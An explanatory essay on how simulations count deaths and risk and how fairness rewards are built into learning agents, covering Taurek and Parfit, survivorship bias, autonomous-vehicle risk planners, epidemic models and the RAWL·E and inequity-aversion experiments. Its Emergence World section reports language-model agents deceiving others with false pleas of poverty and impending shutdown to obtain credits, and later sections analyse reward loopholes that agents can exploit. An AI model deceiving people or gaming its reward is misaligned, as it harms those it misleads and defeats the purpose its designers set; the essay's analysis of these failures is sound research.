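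When an agent dies, the program can delete it or keep it and mark it as dead. The epidemic model in *Elementary Effects Analysis of factors controlling COVID-19 infections in computational simulation* (2020) keeps dead agents and includes "dead" among the possible states, along with susceptible, infected and recovered.

### Three ways to add up danger

Suppose that r<sub>i</sub> is villager i's risk of drowning and L<sub>i</sub> is the number of seasons that villager would otherwise live. Three common measures are:

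- Expected deaths = r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>n</sub>
- Highest individual risk = the largest of r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, …, r<sub>n</sub>
- Expected seasons of life lost = r<sub>1</sub>L<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub>L<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>n</sub>L<sub>n</sub>

| Measure (lower is better) | Open access | Family quotas | Low equal quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.40 | 0.20 | **0.15** |
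| Highest individual risk | 0.20 | **0.05** | 0.15 |
| Expected seasons of life lost | **4.8** | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Each policy protects life best by one of the measures. The last row is based on the simplifying assumption that anyone who drowns does so at the start. If they drowned after five seasons instead, the losses would be 2.8, 4.2 and 5.25 seasons, in the same order.

These figures cover only drowning, because the village has no other cause of death. Under the low equal quota, all four villagers catch less than they need. If their hunger added more than about 0.0125 to each villager's risk of death, family quotas would have the fewest expected deaths.

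None of the three measures reflects whether people die separately or together. Suppose all four villagers under family quotas fish from one boat, which has a 5% chance of sinking and killing everyone aboard. Each person's risk is still 0.05, so the table does not change, but the whole village dies in one run in 20. With four separate boats and independent accidents, that would happen in one run in 160,000.

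The average number of deaths in the worst 5% of runs, a measure financial analysts call conditional value at risk, does show the difference. It is 1.8 under open access and 1 under the low equal quota. Under family quotas, it is 1.3 if the villagers use separate boats and 4 if they share one. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar result for a self-driving car near a pedestrian. The ranking of the car's possible paths depends heavily on whether the designer uses the expected outcome, the worst case or the average of the bad cases, and no path is best by every measure.

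### Whether the numbers should count

The expected number of deaths is a sensible measure only if it is worse when more people die. The philosopher John Taurek denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his example, a rescuer has one dose of a drug. David needs all of it to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each. Most people think the rescuer should save the five, but Taurek thought it permissible to save David. He said he would flip a coin to give everyone an equal chance.

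In one argument, Taurek claimed that David could permissibly save himself if the choice were his, and assumed that whatever is permissible for David is permissible for anyone else. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David is permitted to save his *own* life. A rescuer who gives David the drug is not saving his own life, so the permission does not extend to the rescuer.

Taurek also rejected adding up different people's losses. He argued that if many people each have a minor headache, nobody has a migraine, and if five people die, nobody loses five lives. Parfit agreed that nobody experiences the total but denied that this matters. In his view, fifty headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one headache, and the same is true if fifty people have one each. If suffering did not add up across people, it would be no worse for a million people to be in pain than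 for one person to be.

Someone can count how many people are harmed without believing that enough small harms outweigh a large one. Parfit allows that it may be right to prevent one much greater harm first, for instance because the victim would otherwise be the worst-off person. That reasoning is closer to measuring the highest individual risk.

Both philosophers also appealed to equality. Taurek thought that a policy of always saving the larger group does not show equal concern for each person. Parfit thought that it does: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that equality supports neither side, and separates two properties that a rule for choosing may have:

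- **Anonymity.** Exchanging people's names does not affect the choice.
- **Responsiveness.** If two options are tied, one more person's interest in an option breaks the tie.

Majority voting has both properties. A rule that lets any voter veto a change is anonymous but not responsive, since one more vote for the change does not remove the veto. Muñoz compares Taurek's view to the veto rule and concludes that it also treats people as equals. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have argued that if adding a person to one side of a tie makes no difference, that person has not really counted. Muñoz answers that they are demanding responsiveness, which someone can reject while still treating everyone as an equal.

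The highest individual risk is anonymous but not responsive. If a second villager joined Y1 on guard and faced the same danger, expected deaths under the low equal quota would double to 0.30, but the highest individual risk would stay at 0.15.

Minimising the highest individual risk is harmless in a village of four but can lead to many deaths in a large population. A modeller who uses this measure would choose to expose 1,000 people to a 0.05 risk of death rather than one person to a 0.15 risk, although the first option leads to 50 expected deaths. Minimising expected deaths can also give disturbing results, such as choosing one certain death over a 0.05 risk for each of 21 people. Most people would probably reject both choices, which is a good reason to report both measures.

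In Taurek's example the deaths are certain, whereas the villagers face only risks. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* argues that much of the reasoning also applies when a rescuer can try to help one person or another, with different chances of success.

### Lives or years of life

Open access loses the fewest expected seasons of life because all the danger falls on X2 and Y2, who have only 12 seasons left. That is a reason to choose open access only if a young person's death is worse than an old person's.

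Supporters of counting years point out that a rescue only postpones death, and that a simple count of deaths gives the same value to a rescue that adds one season as to one that adds 40. Another argument is that counting years is fairer, because an old villager has already had most of a normal lifespan (a "fair innings", as British writers often say), while a young one who drowns has not. Parfit's discussion of pain offers some support for this view, because he thinks we should judge who is worst off by their whole lives.

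Critics reply that the measure discriminates against the old. The philosopher John Harris argued that anyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the rest of their life, however long that is, and that this loss matters equally for everyone. The measure also gives less protection to people whose life expectancy is short because of poverty or disability, and so adds to their disadvantage. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency abandoned an analysis that had valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults, after opponents called it a "senior death discount".

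Under the low equal quota, if the council moved guard duty from Y1 to Y2 and the danger stayed the same, expected deaths would remain at 0.15, but the expected loss would fall from 6.0 seasons to 1.8. A modeller who minimises lost seasons will therefore give the dangerous work to the old. This breaks anonymity if age is a personal characteristic like family, but not if the villagers' remaining seasons are part of what they stand to lose, because equal losses then count equally.

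The village could avoid much of this conflict by sharing the danger. If all four villagers took turns on guard and were equally good at it, each would face a risk of about 0.04. Expected deaths would stay close to 0.15, and the expected loss would be about 4 seasons, so the low equal quota would do best on all three measures. The original ranking therefore depended partly on having one person do all the guarding.

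### When the dead drop out of the data

If the program deletes dead agents, averages cover only the survivors, and a death can look like progress. Statisticians call this kind of error survivorship bias. Suppose four agents have well-being scores of 2, 8, 8 and 8, and the agent with a score of 2 dies:

| Measure | Before the death | Dead agent deleted | Dead agent kept at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
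| Minimum | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Mean | 6.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Gini index | 0.17 | 0 | 0.25 |

Deleting the agent improves all three scores, even though no survivor is better off. This error can also hide discrimination. Suppose one group has agents with 8 and 8 and the other has agents with 2 and 8. The gap between the group averages is 3, but it falls to 0 if the agent with 2 dies and is deleted.

The error becomes dangerous when an algorithm searches for the rules that score best. Rules that raise the worst-off agent from 2 to 7 produce a minimum of 7, while rules that let that agent die produce a minimum of 8 among the survivors. An algorithm that maximises the minimum among survivors will select the rules that let the agent die.

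One remedy is to keep dead agents in the data with a score of zero, as in the last column. This works only if zero is worse than any life in the model. On a scale that allows negative well-being, the death of an agent with a score of −1 would still raise the mean. The minimum also does not change after the first death, because it is 0 whether one agent has died or all four have. In a run of several generations, almost everyone who ever lived will eventually be dead, so the modeller has to decide how long each zero should count. A reasonable choice is the number of steps the agent would otherwise have lived.

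The other remedy is to count deaths separately and report them next to every average. This needs no assumption about how bad death is, but it leaves the modeller with two numbers to compare. Only this remedy would help in the village, where a drowning does not change the catches. Recording the time and cause of each death makes the count more useful.

### Harm done and lives kept

A model needs separate variables for the harm agents do ("do not harm") and whether they survive ("keep alive"), because a count of deaths does not show whether any agent caused them. In the village, nobody attacks anyone, so a measure of violence would be zero under all three policies, although expected deaths ranged from 0.15 to 0.40.

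The *Emergence World* experiment illustrates the difference. Akkil and colleagues ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten language-model agents. In each of four towns, a single model controlled all the agents, and the fifth town had a mixture of models. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy. They started with three and could get more by winning grants that other agents voted on, receiving gifts or stealing.

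Akkil and colleagues use 11 indicators. One covers the size of the population, including how many agents are alive at the end. Another counts successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. A third includes the Gini index of credits, which they compute only over survivors:

| Model in control | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Gini index among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 0.48 |
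| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | The most, rising throughout | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 3 | A rapid rise, then a plateau | 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | A rapid rise until the agents died | None |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Almost none | None |

Crime counts alone can be a misleading measure of safety. All ten Gemini agents survived in the town with the most crime. The town where all ten GPT-5-mini agents died had almost no crime and would rank among the safest by that measure. Those agents never voted on a proposal, so they cannot have voted one another out, and they presumably ran out of energy.

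The separation between violence and death comes partly from the rules. Agents die only from lack of energy or by vote, so a punch cannot kill directly, and a violent town can keep everyone alive more easily than it could in reality. Theft can still endanger a victim by taking the credits needed to recharge. The instructions also gave agents a reason to fight. They described violence as criminal but listed punching as one way to restore influence, which was one of an agent's needs.

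The count of crimes also misses harm through speech. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. This included 18 cases in which agents with credits claimed to have none, often while warning that they would soon shut down. Such a false plea can take credits from an agent that needs them to live.

The Gini index can hide deaths because it measures inequality only among survivors. In the mixed town, it covers three of the original ten agents. Counting the seven dead agents as having zero credits would raise it from 0.59 to 0.88. In the two towns where everyone died, the index has no value, so a chart of inequality omits the worst outcomes. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that the index covers only survivors, and they report the number of survivors separately. They are less careful when they label the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", a category whose definition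 requires an intact population.

This is limited evidence about the models. The researchers work for Emergence AI, the company that built the platform, and they show one representative run for each town. They say repeated runs had similar overall outcomes but different numbers, and they make no statistical claims about which model is better. The distinction between harming and keeping alive still holds, because a single run is enough to show that the two counts can diverge.

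### Who bears the risk on the road

In traffic, the same action can protect one person and endanger another. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that takes this into account. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023. The planner generates many possible paths for a self-driving car and estimates each road user's risk on each path:

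R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the expected harm, from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from US crash data on serious injuries and depends on the type of road user, the angle and area of impact, and how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. That change depends on mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 32 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by 30 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. The model deliberately excludes age and sex, so it does not count years of life.

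Five principles guide the choice of path:

- **Lowest overall risk.** Minimise the average of everyone's R.
- **Equality.** Minimise the average difference in R between pairs of road users.
- **Priority for the worst-off.** Minimise the greatest possible harm H, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility.** Give somewhat less weight to risks that people bring on themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules.
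- **Maximum acceptable risk.** Reject any path above a set risk if a path below it is available.

In the village, the third principle cannot separate the policies, because someone could drown under each of them and H is 1 every time. The first two give:

| Cost | Open access | Family quotas | Low equal quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.0375** |
| Average difference in risk | 0.133 | **0** | 0.075 |
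| Sum | 0.233 | **0.05** | 0.1125 |

Family quotas rank first when the weights are equal. The low equal quota would rank above them only if average risk had more than six times the weight of equality.

Equal weights can also cause levelling down. Suppose one path gives two people risks of 0.01 and 0.03, another gives both of them 0.03, and the worst possible harm is the same on both paths. The average risk and the difference add up to 0.04 for the first path and 0.03 for the second, so the planner would choose the second, tripling one person's risk without helping the other.

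The preprint's formula divides the total risk by the number of road users but does not divide the reduction it makes under the responsibility principle. If the planner followed this formula literally, with four road users and a responsibility of 0.5, it would score better by endangering the responsible person. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the planner never tries to do this, so the program may well include the missing division.

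They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with equal weights and without the responsibility principle, and compared it with two alternatives. A "selfish" planner minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users:

| Planner | Risk to the car | Risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists |
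|---|---|---|
| Standard | Higher than under the other two | Higher than under the other two |
| Selfish | Low | Lower than under the standard planner |
| Ethical | About the same as under the selfish planner | Lowest |

According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the ethical planner shifted some risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, reducing their risk by more than it increased the car's. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced greater risk than the car did, because a collision hurts them more.

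Part of this result is automatic, because the ethical planner minimised the same risk estimates that the researchers used to judge it. The harm in simulated accidents is a more independent test. By that measure, the ethical planner was only slightly better than the selfish one for road users outside the car, although there were few accidents to compare. Another limitation is that the other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

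Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, report that critics said the planner took ethical principles out of context and combined some that can conflict. Their own objection is that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. It may calculate that overtaking through another driver's blind spot is safe, but the other driver does not know that. Their own planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other people are about what the car will do.

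Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios with a car that minimised its own risk, other people's risk or the average of the two. The car that used the average took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk itself than the car that considered only its own, and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The purely altruistic car had the highest overall risk because it put itself in so much danger. The researchers set other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at three levels, so the simulations did not test how well a car could estimate it on a real road.

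Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, adapt the risk measure of Geisslinger and colleagues for a car that learns by trial and error. The designer sets a limit on expected risk over time and does not have to choose a numerical penalty for death in the agent's reward. Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary traffic data, so the training program replays them more often. Li and Okhrin report lower ethical risk than with the comparison methods.

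### Deaths and other needs in an epidemic

A policy that prevents deaths may also deprive people of income, social contact or schooling. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Dignum, Davidsson and colleagues presented ASSOCC, an agent-based simulation that lets decision-makers explore these effects together, in *Analysing the combined health, social and economic impacts of the corovanvirus pandemic* (2020). They argued that models of how the virus spreads cannot by themselves show the economic and social consequences of measures such as lockdowns.

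ASSOCC's agents have needs, such as safety, belonging and financial survival, which compete when an agent decides what to do. An agent that stays at home is safer from infection but may become lonely and eventually go out to meet friends. The number of deaths under a lockdown therefore depends partly on how well the lockdown meets needs unrelated to health.

A government cannot infer how many jobs a life is worth from the weight that an agent gives to its own safety, because people who take risks to see their friends have not agreed that others may die for the economy. Dignum and colleagues present health, social and economic consequences together, which leaves that judgement to the model's users. *COVID-ABS* (2020) also covers health and the economy, with agents that represent people, households, businesses and the government.

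Even a modeller who gives life absolute priority needs some of these economic variables, because people can die from poverty. If the program records only deaths from infection, a lockdown that leaves people unable to afford food or medicine will look safer than it is. The modeller can correct this by adding a risk of death from poverty and recording the cause of each agent's death.

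## Writing a value into a learning agent's reward

A simulation can also use the formula for an outcome measure to calculate the agents' rewards as it runs. The formula then influences every decision, and the agents can learn to exploit any flaw in it.

### How a reward changes behaviour

A learning agent begins by acting more or less at random and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each step, it corrects that estimate:

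Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new state, "max" is the highest estimate available there, γ is the discount factor, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a fisher's estimate for sailing is 10. The fisher sails and lands 4 fish (r = 4), and the highest estimate in the new state is 8. With γ at 0.97 and α at 0.1, the estimate for sailing rises to 10.18.

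The reward formula does not include the modeller's reason for choosing it. An agent whose reward rises as the Gini index of catches falls will learn to do whatever lowers the index. A villager with a large catch could lower it by sharing fish or by throwing them overboard.

Expected deaths are a reasonable way to compare the village's three policies, because people fish under all of them. But if the villagers were learning agents that lost reward for drowning and gained none for catching fish, they would learn never to leave the harbour, and nobody would eat. Economists call this kind of problem Goodhart's law, often summarised as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

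Similarly, the sustainability measure from the apple game gives a high score to villagers who stop fishing for five seasons and then catch all the fish. If the measure is used only to assess outcomes, it misleads the modeller only when the villagers happen to fish that way, but using it as the reward gives them an incentive to do so.

### A bonus for helping the worst-off

Woodgate and colleagues call their berry-gatherers RAWL·E agents, after Rawls. Four of them live on a grid with 12 berries. An agent's well-being is the number of days it has left to live, where a day is one time step:

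Well-being = (health + 0.1 × berries carried) / 0.01

Eating a berry adds 0.1 to an agent's health and each day subtracts 0.01, so a berry provides ten days of health. Eating a berry that the agent already carries leaves its well-being unchanged, because well-being includes those ten days whether the berry is in the agent's bag or already eaten.

Each agent repeats the following steps:

1. It observes its own health and berries, the distance to the nearest berry, and everyone's well-being.
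2. It moves, eats a berry or throws one to another agent.
3. It picks any berry at its location and loses a day's health.
4. Its "ethics module" compares the lowest well-being in the society before and after the action, and produces a bonus of 0.4 if this minimum rose or a penalty of 0.4 if it fell.
5. It adds the result to its ordinary reward and learns from the sum, using a neural network in place of a table of estimates.

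Woodgate and colleagues compare the bonus to happiness at helping someone and the penalty to guilt. But they describe the penalty in two ways. In their formula it applies to any fall in the minimum, while in their account of the experiment it applies only to an agent that could have raised the minimum and did something else.

The comparison society has no ethics module, but its agents still get a reward for throwing berries to others. These are the rewards in full:

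| Event | Comparison agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Survive to the end of the run | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Eat a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Pick a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throw a berry to another agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try to eat without a berry | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Try to throw without a berry, a recipient or enough health | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Die | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Raise the minimum | 0 | 0.4 |
| Make no difference to the minimum | 0 | 0 |
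| Lower the minimum, or miss a chance to raise it | 0 | −0.4 |

In one of the two test scenarios, each agent can pick berries only in its own allotment, and some allotments grow more than others. Over 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps, the averages were:

| Outcome | Comparison society | RAWL·E society |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
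| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Length of run, in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

(The running text of the paper gives the comparison society's total well-being as 20.60, which is actually the number of berries the RAWL·E society ate.)

The rise in the lowest well-being is expected, because the agents received a bonus for raising it. The lower Gini index and higher total well-being are better evidence, because the agents received no direct reward for either. But neither difference in berries eaten is statistically significant, so the extra well-being presumably consisted mostly of berries in the agents' bags. The difference in run length is statistically significant but negligible, at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

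In the other scenario, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. The results were similar. The Gini index fell from 0.12 to 0.07, and the lowest well-being rose from 5.81 to 7.69. Agents in both scenarios learned habits such as throwing a berry when they were healthy and a neighbour was doing badly. Woodgate and colleagues count a habit as a norm once 90% of the agents share it.

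The experiment is hard to interpret because its published settings do not fit its results. An agent that starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 per step still has 4.5 after 50 steps, so no agent could die and every agent's well-being would be in the hundreds. Anyone reproducing the experiment should check the settings in the public code.

The other problem is that the two societies differ in more than the bonus. Woodgate and colleagues reduced the RAWL·E agents' rewards for picking and eating so that these agents would not simply receive more reward overall. That is a sensible precaution, but it also makes eating less attractive relative to throwing. Consider an agent that holds a berry and could raise the minimum by throwing it:

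| Choice | Comparison agent | RAWL·E agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the berry | 1.0 | 0.8, or 0.4 with the penalty for a missed chance |
| Throw it to the worst-off agent | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Immediate reward favors eating for the comparison agent and throwing for the RAWL·E agent. If eating still earned 1.0 and missing a chance carried no penalty, it would favor eating for the RAWL·E agent too. A third society with the reduced rewards but no ethics module would show how much of the difference comes from that module.

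### The price of a death

A reward table puts everything on one scale, so it sets exchange rates between things that the modeller may never have meant to compare. A RAWL·E agent gets a reward of 1.0 for surviving to the end and a penalty of 1.0 for dying, a difference of 2.0. That equals the reward for eating two and a half berries, or for raising the minimum five times. Picking a berry also earns a reward, so picking and eating one and a quarter berries is enough to earn 2.0. For a comparison agent, picking and eating one berry is enough.

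The total reward an agent loses by dying depends on when it dies, because a dead agent collects no more reward. An agent that would have picked and eaten five more berries loses a further 8.0. Discounting reduces the loss, because the survival reward comes only at the end. With a discount factor of 0.97, a reward of 1.0 that is 40 steps away is worth 0.30 now.

The penalty for death applies only to the agent that dies. A neighbour that could have saved it loses at most 0.4 for each missed chance, half the reward for eating a berry. Dead agents leave the grid, so if the program computed the minimum over living agents only, the survivors could receive a bonus when the worst-off agent died, a form of survivorship bias.

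A larger penalty for drowning does not fully solve the problem because, as with a fine for sailing in a storm, the fisher should still sail whenever the extra catch outweighs the expected penalty. Suppose a fisher earns 1 for each fish and loses D for drowning, and a trip brings 4 extra fish and a 0.02 risk of drowning. The fisher should sail if 0.02 × D is less than 4, which is true for a penalty of 100 but not for 300. Even with a penalty of 1,000, the fisher should sail for 4 fish if the risk is below 0.004.

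Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that changing rewards combines different objectives on a single scale and allows implicit comparisons between them. They suggest adding explicit prevention of unethical outcomes in future work.

### Earning a bonus without improving anything

RAWL·E's formula considers only whether the minimum rose or fell, so a tiny rise earns as much as a large one. Suppose the minimum is 5.0. Under one policy, it stays there for 11 steps. Under another, it drops to 4.0 in the first step and then climbs by 0.1 in each of the next ten. Without discounting, three possible rewards give:

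| Reward at each step | Minimum stays at 5.0 | Minimum drops, then recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for a rise, −0.4 for a fall | 0 | **3.6** |
| The size of the change | 0 | 0 |
| The level of the minimum | **55** | 49.5 |

The first reward favours the policy that harms the worst-off agent and then slowly reverses the harm. The single fall subtracts 0.4 from the total reward and the ten rises add 4.0, even though the minimum ends where it began.

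The berry-gatherers have little chance to do this, because they can't take well-being from one another and they help in whole berries. In their world, the formula would more often err in the other direction. With the published values, a worst-off agent that gets one berry every ten steps gains nine days in one step and loses one day in each of the other nine. Its well-being ends up unchanged, but the formula gives 0.4 − 3.6, or −3.2. This may be why the experiment penalised only missed chances.

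The reward for throwing also has a loophole. Two agents that pass the same berry back and forth earn 0.5 per throw, so after three throws they have more reward than either society gives for eating it. Woodgate and colleagues do not report agents doing this, and the RAWL·E society ate about as many berries as the other society, so throwing did not replace eating.

Rewarding the level of the minimum removes the incentive to let it drop and recover, but everyone then gets the same reward, including an agent that does nothing while the others feed the worst-off. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. Agents also gain from prolonging the run if the minimum is positive, because each extra step adds reward. If it is negative, each step subtracts reward, so they may do best to end the run early, even by letting everyone die.

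### Potential-based shaping

Programmers ran into such loopholes long before they tried to make agents fair. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give such hints safely. The modeller chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

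F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives an example in which every move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If the modeller adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1. The agent can then go back and forth forever, gaining 1 on each round trip, and never reach the goal. If the modeller instead uses a potential that rises by 3 at each step towards the goal, a step back loses the 3 that the step forward gained. A round trip then earns −2, as it did before the modeller changed the reward.

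The same cancellation happens over a whole run. If F<sub>0</sub> is the extra reward in the first step and the run lasts T steps, the discounted total is:

F<sub>0</sub> + γF<sub>1</sub> + γ²F<sub>2</sub> + … = γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)

The potentials of all the states in between cancel out. The agent's actions cannot change the starting potential. The modeller sets the potential of the end state to zero, or, in a run that never ends, discounting shrinks the first term to zero. Every way of behaving therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best behaviour stays the best. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, additions built from potentials are also the only ones that guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment, apart from trivial changes such as doubling every reward.

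A modeller could use the lowest well-being as the potential. An agent could then gain nothing by letting it drop and recover, but the bonus would not make a selfish agent fairer. If eating every berry was the best behaviour before, it still would be. Potential-based shaping can help an agent learn faster, which is useful when the original reward already contains the value. A reward that makes a selfish agent share has to change which behaviour is best, so it cannot have the guarantee that potential-based shaping gives, and the modeller has to check it for loopholes.

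The conclusion is slightly weaker when several agents learn at once. Their behaviour may settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) and *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) both prove that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. But shaping can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko show that it has the same effect as giving an agent different initial estimates, so the agent tries different actions early on and the others respond to them.

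For example, suppose two fishers get 3 each if both leave a spawning ground alone and 2 each if both fish there. If only one fishes there, that fisher gets 2 and the other gets 0. Both leaving it alone and both fishing are equilibria, and shaping might lead the fishers to the better one. If the only equilibrium were for both to fish, shaping could not produce another. In *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko found that shaping changed a group's final performance "for better or worse" in a simulated football exercise.

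### Envy and guilt

The RAWL·E bonus concerns the worst-off agent, whoever that is. Inequity aversion makes each agent compare itself with the others. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999 to explain why people in experiments give up money for the sake of fairness. If agent i receives r<sub>i</sub> and there are N agents, its utility is:

U<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − α / (N − 1) × Σ<sub>j</sub> max(r<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>, 0) − β / (N − 1) × Σ<sub>j</sub> max(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>, 0)

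Here α is the weight on being behind, roughly envy, and β is the weight on being ahead, roughly guilt.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned this formula into a reward for learning agents. Agents in a simulation seldom receive rewards at the same moment, so comparing them step by step would make whoever had just eaten look rich. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

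e<sub>j</sub>(t) = γλ × e<sub>j</sub>(t − 1) + r<sub>j</sub>(t)

If γλ is 0.9, an apple from ten steps ago counts for 0.35. (Anyone who copies the paper's full formula should note that the guilt term has a misprint and compares another agent's total with itself.)

Groups of five agents played two games. In Harvest, a variant of the apple game, agents have to limit how many apples they pick. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to remove waste from the water supply. In both games, picking an apple earns a reward of 1, and an agent can fine another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

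| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement, with two of the five agents regularly cleaning | Small improvement |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even with only one envious agent |

Hughes and colleagues attribute the pattern to what agents can do to reduce their discomfort. In Cleanup, a guilty agent quickly learns that cleaning reduces its guilt by producing apples for others. In Harvest, cooperating means leaving apples alone, and the guilt signal changes too erratically for agents to learn this. Envious agents fine others at the moment they take too much. Delaying the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest removed the benefit.

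Both emotions have drawbacks. Each successful fine destroys as much reward as 51 apples provide, and Hughes and colleagues describe the resulting cooperation in Harvest as grossly inefficient. Counting only the apples eaten would miss this loss. Guilt destroys no reward, but it works only if most of the group feels it, because selfish agents can exploit guilty ones.

Envy can also lead to levelling down. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and gave the poorer agent a button that removed the richer agent's remaining apples. Pressing it gained the poorer agent no apples, so a selfish agent had no reason to press it, but an envious one did.

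The weights that worked best in the two games, 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt, would have a similar effect in the village. Under family quotas, Y1 lands 16 fish while X1 and X2 land 24 each. Y1's utility is 16 − 5/3 × (8 + 8), or about −10.7. Under the low equal quota, Y1's utility is 12, so Y1 would prefer that policy even though it gives everyone less. X1's guilt about the two Ys is equivalent to losing only 0.27 fish.

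The approach is still in use, and several papers from 2026 modify it:

- *Fairness over Equality* (2026), from February, addresses cases in which agents' situations are unequal. If one villager needs more fish than another, for instance, a penalty for any difference in catch could discourage a fair division.
- *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), from July, combines concern for others' rewards with concern for equality. It compares the combination with selfish agents, inequity-averse agents and agents that each receive the group's average reward.
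- *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026), from August, draws on neuroscience to design a guilt reward.
- *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), from October, deals with agents that cannot observe one another's rewards. The agents in Hughes and colleagues' games could see everyone's running total, which people in a real village usually cannot.

### Rewards from moral theories

Inequity aversion began as a description of how people behave. A modeller can also start from a moral theory. In their 2023 paper *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi gave learning agents utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based rewards in simple two-player games. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) is a systematic review of the wider field.

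Two fishers can illustrate these rewards. If both hold back, each lands 3 fish, and if both overfish, each lands 2. If only one overfishes, that fisher lands 4 and the other lands 1. The table shows the first fisher's reward for holding back, then for overfishing, with the moral bonus and penalty set at 5. It assumes the second fisher made the same choice in the previous round.

| Type of reward | Formula | If the other holds back | If the other overfishes |
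|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own catch | 3 or **4** | 1 or **2** |
| Utilitarian | Sum of both catches | **6** or 5 | **5** or 4 |
| Duty | −5 for overfishing after the other held back | **0** or −5 | 0 or 0 |
| Virtue of equality | 1 − (difference in catch / total catch) | **1** or 0.4 | 0.4 or **1** |
| Virtue of kindness | 5 for holding back | **5** or 0 | **5** or 0 |

All four moral rewards favour holding back when the other fisher does, but they differ when the other overfishes. The utilitarian and the kind fisher keep holding back and land only 1 fish each round, so a selfish partner can exploit them. The fisher who values equality overfishes too, because landing 2 each is equal. The dutiful fisher has no reason to prefer either action, because its duty covers only partners who cooperated. Two virtue-based rewards can therefore lead to opposite actions, so a reader cannot predict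 what an agent will do from the label "virtuous" alone.

The utilitarian reward also depends on the numbers in the game in a way that the kindness reward does not. If a lone overfisher landed 6 fish instead of 4, the total catch would be 7, more than the 6 that two restrained fishers land. The utilitarian would then overfish whenever the other held back, while the kind fisher would still hold back.

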